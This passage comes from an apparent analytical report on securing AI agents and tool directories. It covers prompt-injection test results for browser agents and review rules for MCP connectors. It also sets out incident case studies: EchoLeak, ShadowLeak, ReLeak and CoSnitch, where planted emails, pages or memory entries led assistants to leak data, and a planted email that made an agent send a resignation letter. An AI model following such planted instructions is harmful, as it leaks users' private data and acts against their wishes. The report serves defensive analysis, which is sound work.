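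With both probes and the action classifier, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 in the harder test. The attack success rate for Fable 5 was 0.3%, and Anthropic says it checked that every success involved a low-severity scenario. Anthropic keeps the 129 environments out of training, which makes these results more convincing. But even if no attacks succeed in 129 scenarios, that is statistically compatible with successful attacks in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Attackers will also look for scenarios unlike those tested.

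### What the pilot contributed

Anthropic originally justified the pilot by saying that internal tests can't reproduce the full variety of requests, websites and malicious content that people encounter. It planned to use what it learned to improve its classifiers, models and permission controls. In December 2025 it said it was ready to expand "after months of real-world testing". It has not published how many attacks pilot users encountered, or an example of an attack that led to a new defence.

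In its November announcement, Anthropic attributes the improvement to better classifiers, red-teaming by human experts, and training Claude on simulated attacks. It could have done most of this without outside users. Some of the attacks in the library come from real-world monitoring, but Anthropic doesn't say what share, or how many of those came from Claude in Chrome. At general availability, the company based its confidence on its defences and didn't cite a low number of incidents during the pilot.

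The models also became harder to fool, though not steadily. In the February test, without safeguards or extended thinking, 16.23% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.5, 5.06% against Opus 4.5 and 0.49% against Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.5 in the red-teamers' test, where attacks succeeded against it at a rate of 31.5%. Probes and the action classifier reduced this to 0.08%. Without them, users who switched to the newer model might have lost some protection.

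Experience with real users seems to have been more useful for finding the safeguards' false alarms. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced updated safeguards that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production traffic. Testers who only launch attacks can't measure the false alarm rate, because it depends on which harmless pages people visit. The updated safeguards may protect less well. With Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%) with the updated safeguards and one (0.26%) with the previous ones, a difference of only two scenarios. The production traffic also came from several products and from far more than the first 1,000 users.

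User requests also shaped the features. According to Anthropic, the link to Claude Code was the most requested. Regardless of what Anthropic learned from the pilot's users, keeping the pilot small limited how many people were exposed while the defences were at their weakest.

Later products can reuse the extension's safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a built-in browser with the same safeguards. Anthropic allowed one week to roll the browser out to the Pro, Max and Team plans, and turned it on by default.

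### A wider launch: ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released its ChatGPT Atlas browser worldwide on 21 October 2025, when Claude in Chrome was still open only to people from the Max waiting list. Anyone with a Mac could use Atlas, even on ChatGPT's free plan. Its agent mode, which could click and type for the user, was available as a preview to all Plus, Pro and Business subscribers at launch.

OpenAI relied on limits within the product. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) says the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs. It paused on certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run the agent while logged out of their accounts. OpenAI reported thousands of hours of red-teaming but warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

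Outsiders found weaknesses almost immediately. Two days after the launch, Fortune (2025) described a demonstration in which the agent clicked a button on a web page that secretly replaced the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link. The user might later paste the link without noticing.

OpenAI found other attacks itself. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The model could test each attempt in a simulator, which returned the agent's reasoning and actions. One resulting attack was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports, so two months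 of wide release had not revealed them. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

The early attack demonstrations do not prove that Anthropic's slower release was safer. A product open to millions attracts more people looking for flaws, and a demonstration that an attack works does not show that it harmed anyone. OpenAI's announcements of Atlas and its security update give no attack success rates to compare with Anthropic's, and neither company's announcements report how many attacks on real users succeeded.

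OpenAI launched its new browser, Atlas, widely, but the browser's agent mode built on ChatGPT agent and, before that, on Operator, which had started with a much smaller group. Atlas and Claude in Chrome also had different restrictions, so any difference in harm could have come from those rather than from the pace of release.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, worked with British and American government institutes and several AI developers on a test of hidden instructions. It compares the models more directly, though not the browsers. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered 2026 models in coding, computer-use and general tool tasks, so it is little help in judging two browser agents released in 2025.

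Atlas's early closure doesn't settle the question either. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) links the closure, set for 9 August 2026, to OpenAI's decision to cut side projects. The agent's features moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). A fair comparison would have required testing both agents against the same attacks at launch and recording how many users encountered real attacks and what happened to those users.

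## How directories review outside tools

Anthropic and OpenAI review the outside tools that developers submit and run further checks while people use them. Both companies have automated much of this work. Neither controls the program that answers a tool call, so a tool can pass the review and behave differently the next day. Anthropic could change Claude in Chrome whenever an attack got through, because it had built both the extension and the model, but it can't rewrite a booking company's server.

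### Submitting a connector

Suppose the booking company wants its MCP server in Claude's directory. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit one, but on company plans only an owner can. The developer enters the server's web address, and Anthropic's portal fetches the list of tools and flags any that lack a title or the required labels. The developer then adds documentation, a privacy policy and a support contact, and states who owns the service behind the tools. According to Anthropic, the developer must also confirm that they have run every tool and accept seven policy statements on subjects such as prompt injection, payments and the collection of conversation data.

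Anthropic scans each submission automatically and, by default, adds it to the directory. A person reviews only some submissions. The developer submits a web address rather than a program, so Anthropic can examine the names, descriptions and schemas that the server sends and call the tools to see what they return, but it can't read the code that produces the answers.

### What each rule guards against

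Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read data and change it. The booking company can't offer one "bookings" tool with a setting that switches between searching, reserving and cancelling. It needs separate tools for reading and writing, and ideally one each for creating, updating and deleting. Separating them limits the damage from the model's mistakes and from planted instructions. If searching and cancelling share a tool, the harness must either ask the user to approve every search or allow cancellations without approval.

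Each tool also needs a label marking it as read-only or as able to modify or delete data. These labels are the hints that help Claude decide when to ask for confirmation, so they protect against the same two faults only if they are accurate. A reviewer who runs a tool with a false label may notice if the tool does something during the test that contradicts the label.

Tool descriptions must state precisely what a tool does and when Claude should use it. They may not direct Claude to call tools the user didn't request, stop it from calling others, or send it elsewhere for further instructions. Anthropic also rejects hidden or encoded text and descriptions that promote products. These rules target malicious tools such as "Fact of the Day", which could use its description to steal a user's WhatsApp history. They also prevent some harmful combinations of tools, because a description can't direct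 Claude to another supplier's tools.

The server must use the developer's own service, or one that the developer has permission to pass requests to. This makes impersonation harder and gives users someone to hold responsible. It should also prevent some accidental faults, such as a tool breaking when another company changes its service without warning. Anthropic's enforcement seems less strict than the rule, however. Its directory policy requires developers to verify that they own or control every address their software connects to, but the company doesn't ask for technical proof that they own the domain. OpenAI does ask for proof, by having developers place a code it gives them at a set address on the domain, which an impostor normally couldn't do.

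Connectors may not transfer money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets unless Anthropic agrees in writing. This rule doesn't make faults less likely, but it limits the harm they can cause. A manipulated model might cancel a dinner through a listed connector, but it shouldn't be able to transfer money out of a bank account.

To protect privacy, the rules also bar tools from searching Claude's memory, the chat history or the user's files. Each tool must work when given valid input, and a tool that returns only "Internal Server Error" fails the review.

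None of these rules keeps planted text, such as the malicious restaurant review, out of a tool's results.

### Verified, Community and Custom

A newly listed connector is normally labeled Community, which means Anthropic has screened it automatically but not reviewed it in depth. If a connector seems especially useful to Claude users, Anthropic may select it for a slower review in which people test each tool. Connectors that pass are labeled Verified and get a checkmark. Developers can't apply for this review. The third label, Custom, is for connectors that users add themselves by web address, which Anthropic doesn't review.

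Anthropic therefore chooses which connectors to test closely by their usefulness rather than their risk. This makes some sense, since a popular tool can harm more people. But a little-used Community connector may have access to someone's whole inbox, and once a user connects it, its tools have the same capabilities as any other connector's. The Community label does restrict a few features, such as websites embedded in the chat. Claude can also suggest any connector in the directory during a conversation, including those that no person has tested.

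Anthropic now promises less about Verified connectors than it did in the summer. On 27 June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* said the company had reviewed them "for quality and security". On 12 July, Anthropic's *Connectors directory* still listed security, reliability and compatibility among the subjects of the review. The current verification page mentions tests for quality and compatibility, but says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that a Verified connector's tools "can change after review". The June version already said that developers could change their tools at any time, but in a general list of advice rather than in the definition of Verified.

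Anthropic may have reduced the security part of the review, or only described the review more accurately. Either way, someone who chose a Verified connector in June because of its security review had a stronger assurance than Anthropic now gives.

### OpenAI's submission process

OpenAI has accepted submissions since December 2025 and now asks for more evidence at the start than Anthropic does. Developers must verify their identity, as individuals or businesses, and publish under that name. If their plugin connects to an MCP server, they must also supply a demonstration account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* gives the example of asking a note-taking plugin to transfer $100, which it should not handle. Such tests can show that a model calls a tool when it should not. Because developers write the tests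 for their own plugins, the tests are more likely to reveal mistakes than deliberate abuse.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* mostly resemble Anthropic's rules. A plugin's description must match what the plugin does and may not persuade the model to prefer one plugin over another. OpenAI does not approve unofficial connectors to other companies' services. Plugins may not carry out money transfers or investment trades, but they may sell physical goods, normally through the seller's own website. OpenAI also forbids general-purpose tools that look up and run operations the developer has not listed separately, because reviewers would never see those operations.

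OpenAI requires one label that Anthropic does not, for tools that reach the public internet or other open-ended sources. Of the required labels, this is the closest to a warning about hostile content. But a tool confined to a private account doesn't need it, even though attackers can plant instructions in private accounts too, as they did with the calendar event and the resignation email described earlier.

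### What happens when a tool changes

After it is listed, the booking company can add, change or remove tools in Claude by updating its own server. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that these changes required no resubmission and that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current guide omits the statement about re-review. The directory policy promises "initial and ongoing reviews", but neither document gives a schedule.

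Anthropic checks changes to a connector's catalogue entry more strictly than changes to its tools. A reviewer has to approve a new icon or tagline, according to Anthropic, but a booking tool could start asking for passport numbers without approval. Anthropic also shows developers how often each connector's calls fail, which would help them spot a server that had stopped working but not one that was collecting more data.

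Anthropic treats Claude's plugins, which package skills and other files, more cautiously than connectors. When a developer changes a plugin's files, Anthropic repeats the security scan and keeps offering the last published version until the new one passes. It can do this because it has the files. It doesn't have a connector's code, but it could still compare the connector's tool descriptions from day to day.

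Once a day, OpenAI fetches the tool definitions from each server published for ChatGPT and compares them with those in use. If the booking company deletes a tool, ChatGPT stops offering it as soon as a scan detects the deletion, so removing a dangerous tool doesn't have to wait for checks. A new tool has to pass automated checks first. A changed tool keeps its old definition until the new version passes, so a new request for passport numbers would not take effect before then.

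A scan of definitions can't detect every change, however. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company stores a tool's definition but not a copy of the server's program, and a change to the program alone takes effect immediately. The booking company could start selling its customers' names without changing the tool's definition.

Microsoft is making a similar change in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Until now, a publisher had to resubmit the whole agent to change a tool, which took days to weeks. Under the new method, Copilot fetches the tools in each session and runs any new or changed ones through classifiers for harmful content and prompt injection before activating them. Microsoft has begun with its own agents and will admit other publishers later. It says the checks together "guarantee" the assurances customers had at publication.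 That claim is too strong, because classifiers make mistakes and these screen tool definitions, not the programs behind them.

| Where the tool appears | What a change to its description requires |
|---|---|
| Claude connector | Nothing beyond updating the server |
| ChatGPT plugin, earlier in 2026 | A new version and a new review |
| ChatGPT plugin, now | Automated checks, with the old description in use until they finish |
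| Microsoft 365 Copilot, fixed list of tools | Resubmission, validation and republication |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, new method | Automated checks during use |

### Checks during use

A reviewer sees a tool before release, usually with sample data and without the user's other tools. A check during use can examine a real call, including its data and the events that led to it, so it is better suited to catching problems that arise after approval. For example, an attacker may plant a malicious restaurant review months after a booking tool is approved, or a user may combine the tool with an email service that the reviewer never considered.

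OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) states that OpenAI "does not vet or certify MCP custom apps". Instead, it screens the prompts involved, blocks known malicious domains, checks actions that could change data and moderates tool calls. In company workspaces, only an owner or administrator can add a custom app. OpenAI says it designed these apps so that users always confirm a change to an outside system, but the same document describes workspace settings for connected apps that require confirmation only before important actions.

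Administrators can also restrict what the model may send to a tool, such as by configuring an email tool to accept only recipients at the company's own domain. If a planted instruction told ChatGPT to forward messages to an attacker elsewhere, the call would fail even if the model followed the instruction and every classifier missed the attack. Another setting blocks newly added actions until an administrator enables them, which gives some protection against a tool changing unnoticed.

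Checks during use cover what passes between ChatGPT and the server, but not what the server does afterwards with a customer's name and telephone number. They also have to work within seconds and with little human help, whereas a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a suspicious tool. The two kinds of check are useful together because a review can keep out an obviously dishonest supplier, and a check during use can stop an honest supplier's tool from passing on someone else's attack.

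### An experiment with voice assistants

For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested how Amazon and Google reviewed voice apps for Alexa and Google Assistant by submitting apps designed to break the rules. Between April 2019 and July 2020, the researchers sent 234 apps to Amazon and 381 to Google. Each broke one of 55 rules, for example by playing advertisements, spreading false information or asking children for personal details.

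Amazon eventually certified all 234 rule-breaking apps, 193 of them at the first attempt. Nine of the 41 initial rejections were for interface problems, so the first review caught the violation in at most 14% of cases. The researchers then programmed the rejected apps to follow the rules for the first few sessions and resubmitted them. Amazon's testers usually tried fewer than three responses, so they never reached the forbidden one. Google certified 148 apps, or 39%, and was stricter with apps for children, certifying 24% of them. Google's reviewers still rejected the rest when the researchers tried the same trick.

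Amazon seems to have trusted what developers wrote on their forms. One children's app asked for full names, though its developer had stated on the form that it collected no personal data. The team found names that Amazon's testers or software had entered into the app, yet Amazon had certified it. Amazon also approved 20 rule-breaking apps on one day after a single account submitted them within ten minutes.

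The 100% figure measures how often a persistent developer got past review, not what share of all bad apps did. Amazon also told the team that it had since added checks, so the result doesn't describe Alexa today. But some of the causes also apply to MCP servers. Developers could host a voice app's program themselves and change it after certification without another review. A connector that misbehaved only after its first five sessions could similarly pass a functional test of each tool. Anthropic's seven policy statements are also declarations by the developer, which are worth little unless someone checks them.

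A later study of 90,194 Alexa apps found another weakness in Alexa's review. An attacker could publish under any developer name, including a well-known company's, according to The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021). OpenAI's identity check addresses this problem.

### What researchers found in OpenAI's earlier stores

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, examined the 1,038 plugins in OpenAI's first plugin store between November 2023 and April 2024. They found that 173 had broken access control, which let outsiders use functions or data meant for authorised users, and that 368 could leak developer credentials, such as the keys that programs use to identify themselves. The store required links to legal documents, but 271 plugins had links that did not work, which a simple automated check could have found.

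OpenAI replaced these plugins with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share. GPTs could call outside services through "Actions". *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* describes 4,592 Actions from OpenAI's store and others. According to the 2024 study, some collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what data they collected.

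Disclosure still looked poor two years later. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) found that about 35% of the data fields in 5,286 GPTs could carry personal or sensitive information, and that only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies disclosed everything. The missing disclosure is more serious than the presence of these fields, since some services need personal data, such as the name and telephone number for a restaurant reservation.

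*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy but did not review what the policy contained. One GPT linked to a placeholder address at example.com. Rules on content were also hard to enforce. OpenAI banned GPTs for romantic relationships, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" in the store still returned several.

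These studies counted only the faults that remained in the stores, so they can't show what share OpenAI's review caught. To measure that, researchers would have to submit tools with known faults, as Cheng and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the current Claude or ChatGPT directory. *Ads for Agents* (2026) searched a range of catalogues, including Claude's, for MCP servers that serve advertisements. It confirmed 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents, 27 of which had their own MCP server. OpenAI bans advertisements in plugins and Anthropic rejects promotional tool descriptions, so both have a growing industry to keep out. But this survey, too, covers only what is already in the catalogues, not what reviewers rejected.

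### Waiting for re-approval

App makers complained to Bloomberg about slow approval, and posts on OpenAI's developer forum give examples. In the thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer says their first review took about two and a half months and ended in a mistaken rejection, which OpenAI reversed on appeal. Another had waited almost two months to fix a small interface bug. A third found a bug after approval, held the app back to spare users from it, and expected to wait another three months for approval of the fix.

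An OpenAI employee eventually wrote in the same thread that publication should now be much faster and asked developers to report any wait of more than a week. The employee explained that the company had rebuilt its systems to handle the number of submissions and had slowed publication to reduce the risks of the change. Rejections without details caused further delay. A developer whose app had failed four times complained, in a reply to OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, of having to guess which tool had the wrong label. People with short waits have little reason to post, so these accounts are not a guide to the typical wait.

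Anthropic's directory has had delays too. A developer who writes as tantuc built a travel connector in four days, then waited another 20 days for approval, from 10 to 30 July 2026. Anthropic already had automated checks for Community connectors by then.

Long waits for review become a security problem when a fix changes what the model reads. Suppose the booking tool has a "notes" field whose description leads ChatGPT to send far more of the conversation than the restaurant needs. The company can immediately make its server discard the extra text, but ChatGPT will keep sending it until OpenAI publishes a new definition. Earlier in 2026, even a small change to a description required a new version and another review, OpenAI's support staff told the developer jbrodriguez in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*.

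This wait lengthens L, the time between the last report a developer needs and the fix. If the booking tool handles 100,000 sessions a day and the fault affects one in 50,000, another 28 incidents would occur during a two-week review, or 180 during a 90-day review. The company could switch the tool off during the review, but then customers couldn't use it to book tables.

Developers could fix many other faults immediately because changes to the server's code didn't need approval. But ChatGPT kept using the approved list of tools while sending every call to the live server, an OpenAI employee explained in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. A developer who changed both at once could break the published app, so the old and new versions had to work side by side until the review ended. In *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, one developer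 called this almost impossible for most companies. The queue also discouraged smaller improvements. A developer in the first thread hesitated to adapt an app for mobile phones because approval might take another 90 days.

OpenAI's daily scans should remove much of this delay, and developers can now request a scan as soon as they have deployed a fix. Changes to a plugin's skills still need a new package and another review, and OpenAI does not estimate how long that review will take. If a developer appeals a scan's finding, OpenAI pauses automatic updates to the plugin's tools, so the developer has to withdraw the appeal to make an urgent change to them.

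## Failures in first-party and approved integrations

Even a perfect review of a tool and its maker would not stop prompt injection, because an honest tool can deliver content in which someone else has planted instructions. Honest suppliers also make mistakes, and thieves break into their systems. Four well-known companies, Microsoft, OpenAI, Asana and Salesloft, had serious failures of these kinds in 2025, and Microsoft had another in 2026.

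### What vetting a supplier leaves open

When a model's developer vets a booking company, it wants to know whether the company is honest and careful. The argument that this does little against prompt injection has four premises:

1. Vetting provides evidence about the people who make a tool, not about everyone whose words the tool carries.
2. A working tool has to deliver other people's words. An email tool that left out every message from a stranger would be faulty.
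3. A model can't reliably tell instructions in those messages from its user's, as Willison stresses in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).
4. The model acts with its user's permissions, so any instruction it follows can reach whatever the user has connected.

An attacker may therefore succeed just by sending the user an email, without corrupting the supplier or getting a malicious tool into a directory.

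Developers are working to weaken the third premise. For example, training and filters made Claude in Chrome much harder to fool, though only against the attacks that Anthropic and its testers tried. If models became almost impossible to fool, approved tools would be safe from this kind of attack, but the protection would come from the model and its safeguards rather than from vetting the supplier.

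### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. The attack was "zero-click": the victim did not have to click on anything. Copilot searches the user's emails and files for relevant material before answering a question, so it could retrieve the attacker's email during ordinary use.

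Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any files it had fetched. Copilot was already in wide use, and Aim Labs thought it very likely that any organisation with the default settings had been at risk. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the repair in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The attack was a researchers' demonstration, and Microsoft said that nobody had used the flaw against its customers.

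Of the five kinds of fault, this was the one in which a well-made tool passes on hostile content. Microsoft supplied both the assistant and the email service, so there was no partner to review. A longer pilot would probably have missed the flaw too, since it would have attracted few attackers and its participants would have had no reason to send each other planted instructions.

A design restriction could have prevented the leak. Companies could already set Copilot to ignore email from outside, but their salespeople could then no longer ask it to summarise a client's messages. Blocking the routes by which data can leave is less disruptive for users. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the earlier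 cases he had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took. Microsoft could have looked for such routes before launch.

### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's deep research

Radware (2025), another security company, demonstrated a similar attack on OpenAI's deep research about four months after its launch. Deep research can search a user's inbox as well as the web. If someone asked for a summary of the day's emails and one of them contained hidden instructions, the agent could send names, addresses or other private details to the attacker.

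Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the people who found it, and marked it as resolved on 3 September, according to Paganini's timeline in *ShadowLeak*.

Radware cites ChatGPT's 5 million paying business users to indicate the attack's possible reach. The number at risk was probably much lower, because the attack worked only on people who had connected a source such as Gmail and asked deep research to read it. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* lists Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint among the other sources an attacker could have used.

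Radware saw no sign of real attacks, but this is limited evidence that none occurred. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the customer's network, so a company monitoring its own traffic would not have seen it. OpenAI was in a better position to check.

ShadowLeak also relied on hostile content. A closer review of Gmail would not have helped, because Gmail was working correctly when it delivered the mail. A ban on submitting forms, like the one OpenAI put on its first browser, would not have helped either, because deep research leaked the data through the web address it requested. OpenAI could have limited the agent to approved addresses once it had read private mail, but that would have made deep research less useful for questions that need both the inbox and the open web.

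### Central repairs and the return of the same fault

Defenders of first-party tools can reply that a developer that controls the whole product can at least repair it for everyone at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without its customers having to do anything, but people who had installed mcp-remote, the faulty connection program, on their own computers stayed at risk until they updated it.

This is an advantage, but central repairs can still take months. The security company Varonis found a flaw called Reprompt in the consumer version of Copilot, and later found CoSnitch. The Next Web gives the dates for Reprompt, and the United Nations University (UNU) gives those for CoSnitch.

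| Flaw | Product | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT deep research | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch | Copilot | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

CoSnitch also exposed a limit of central repair. Text hidden in a web page could add instructions to Copilot's memory, which persists between conversations. Changing a password or switching devices did not remove them. According to UNU, the only reliable way to clear them is to review and reset the memory by hand, which most users never do.

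ReLeak is the most important comparable case of 2026 because it affected the same product as EchoLeak, more than a year after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more ways an unread email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file or program code. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

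Researchers built the ReLeak attacks, and Cato knows of no affected customers. Some of the coverage still makes ReLeak sound like a crime. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), for example, refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

The same team had exposed a similar flaw, evidently EchoLeak, a year earlier. This time it concluded that "too little progress has been made", according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Security companies have a commercial interest in such conclusions, and Aim Labs used its EchoLeak page to advertise its own protection. Still, the record supports a milder version of the complaint, because Microsoft has repeatedly fixed the flaws that researchers reported and researchers have found others.

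ReLeak also used hostile content, and a longer pilot or a partner review would probably not have caught it, for the same reasons as with EchoLeak. Microsoft had a documented block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox where Copilot runs code, but the block failed. Similarly, crafted content could bypass the restrictions in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode until OpenAI fixed a flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). A restriction protects users from a manipulated model only if it works as documented, so testers need to attack the restriction too.

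### The Asana server

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server that let AI assistants read and change its customers' tasks. Anthropic launched Integrations, which connected Claude to such servers, the same day, and Asana was one of the ten services available at the start, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude with new Integrations feature, upgraded research tool* (2025). Maginative's *Anthropic launches Claude Integrations and Expands Research Capabilities* reports that Integrations was in beta for subscribers to the Max, Team and Enterprise plans.

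The server had a bug that could show one company's projects and tasks to users at another. The bug had apparently been there since the release, and Asana found it on 4 June, 34 days later. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which stressed that the cause was not a hack. There was no sign that anyone had looked at another company's data. Asana asked customers to check what they had received through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

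About 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers had used the feature, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. The share was below 1% mostly because customers had to turn the feature on themselves. This kind of staging kept the number of exposed companies small, but it didn't help find the bug quickly.

The fault was an honest mistake, and either a pilot or a partner review could have caught it. The pilot would have needed more than one company, because with only one there would have been no other company's data to leak. A reviewer could have set up test accounts at two invented companies and tried to read one company's tasks from the other. Anthropic now requires developers to confirm that they have run every tool, but a developer could do that from one account and see nothing wrong. Asana would have prevented the leak if it had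 strictly separated its customers' data.

Asana took the server offline as soon as it found the bug, so the exposure ended almost immediately. The server returned on 17 June, according to the status messages copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), and users had to reconnect to it themselves. Asana had told the affected customers only the day before. The quick shutdown slightly weakens the argument for first-party tools, since anyone who runs a tool on their own servers can stop or repair it for all users. But Anthropic couldn't have repaired Asana's code. It could only have disconnected the server, and only if it knew about the bug.

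### The theft through Salesloft's Drift

Unlike the other failures, the attack on Drift caused confirmed harm. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Its customers connected it to other business software, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To connect it, a company gives Drift an OAuth token, which lets it access certain data without a password.

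An attacker stole these tokens and used them from 8 to 18 August 2025 to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report on Google's investigation, found that the attacker then searched the data for passwords and other keys that might open further systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

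On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from AppExchange, its marketplace for outside software. This ended the attacker's access to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators advised customers to treat every key stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

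Drift does not fit any of the five kinds of fault well. The closest is a mistake in a tool built in good faith, because a supplier had failed to protect its customers' keys. The attacker used access that hundreds of companies had already approved, and did not have to fool a language model or change the tool.

Vetting favours established companies, but these may hold keys to hundreds of customers' data, which makes them more attractive targets than an unknown programmer's server. Salesforce would have learned little about this risk from a longer pilot, since few thieves would have bothered to steal a handful of tokens. A closer review of how Salesloft stored the tokens might have helped, though a company can pass such a review and still have its tokens stolen a year later.

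Restricting what the tokens could do would have been more dependable. A stolen token is less useful if it expires soon or opens only the few records a chat agent needs. For this reason, Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to shorten their sessions. A limit on bulk copying could also have slowed the theft.

Thieves used the same method again in 2026. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue, a market research platform, noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June and later confirmed that someone had used its integrations to reach customers' data in Salesforce and other sales software. At least five of the affected customers were cybersecurity firms, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026). If such firms can't identify a supplier whose credentials are about to be stolen, most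 other customers are unlikely to manage it.

An attacker broke into Vercel, a web hosting company, through an AI tool. Vercel disclosed the break-in on 19 April 2026. According to the security group NHIMG, the attacker compromised Context.ai, which made an AI office suite, and used that access to get into a Vercel employee's Google account and then Vercel's internal systems. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the attack compromised the credentials of a limited subset of Vercel's customers.

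Airbyte, which moves data between business systems, lost stored customer credentials on 16 and 17 November. About 20% of its cloud customers may have been affected. Tricot (2026) reports in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that the company has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that give less access. Airbyte's MCP server was still offline for security tests in early December.

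### Tools that are safe alone and dangerous together

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak all involved Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In each case, a single company's product contained all three elements. Users can also combine them by using separate tools together, as in these invented examples.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
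|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to a company's internal files | Yes | No | No |
| Restaurant reviews | No | Yes | No |
| Text messages to any number | No | No | Yes |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer could reasonably approve any of the first three tools. The file tool can't send anything, the review tool has no access to private data, and the messaging tool receives only what the model gives it. But if a user connects all three, an attacker could plant a review that instructs the model to look up the company's salaries and text them to a stranger, and each tool would still work as its reviewer expected.

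A reviewer who checks one tool at a time never sees this combination, and reviewing every combination in advance isn't practical. Suppose a directory has 300 tools, each with only one of the three capabilities, and 100 tools for each capability. Users can choose about 4.5 million groups of three tools, and a million of those have all three capabilities. Real directories are worse in one respect, because an email tool can have all three by itself.

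The read-only labels that directories require solve only part of this problem. A tool that fetches web pages can be accurately labeled read-only because it changes nothing, but as ShadowLeak showed, it can leak private data in the addresses it requests. OpenAI's extra label for tools that reach the public internet would at least identify such a tool.

Suppliers can't judge the combination either, since they don't know what else a customer has connected. Atlassian's Jira and Confluence were also among the first ten services in Claude's Integrations. The company describes using its products through MCP as "a customer-elected action" and recommends that customers take precautions before they let AI agents use their data. The warning is fair, but it leaves the decision to people who may never have heard of prompt injection.

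### Permission rules for whole sessions

Willison argues that vendors can't protect users who mix tools themselves, so users have to avoid the combination. That seems too pessimistic about what the assistant's developer can do. The assistant's harness has the full list of tools in the session and carries out every call, so it can apply rules that no reviewer or supplier could.

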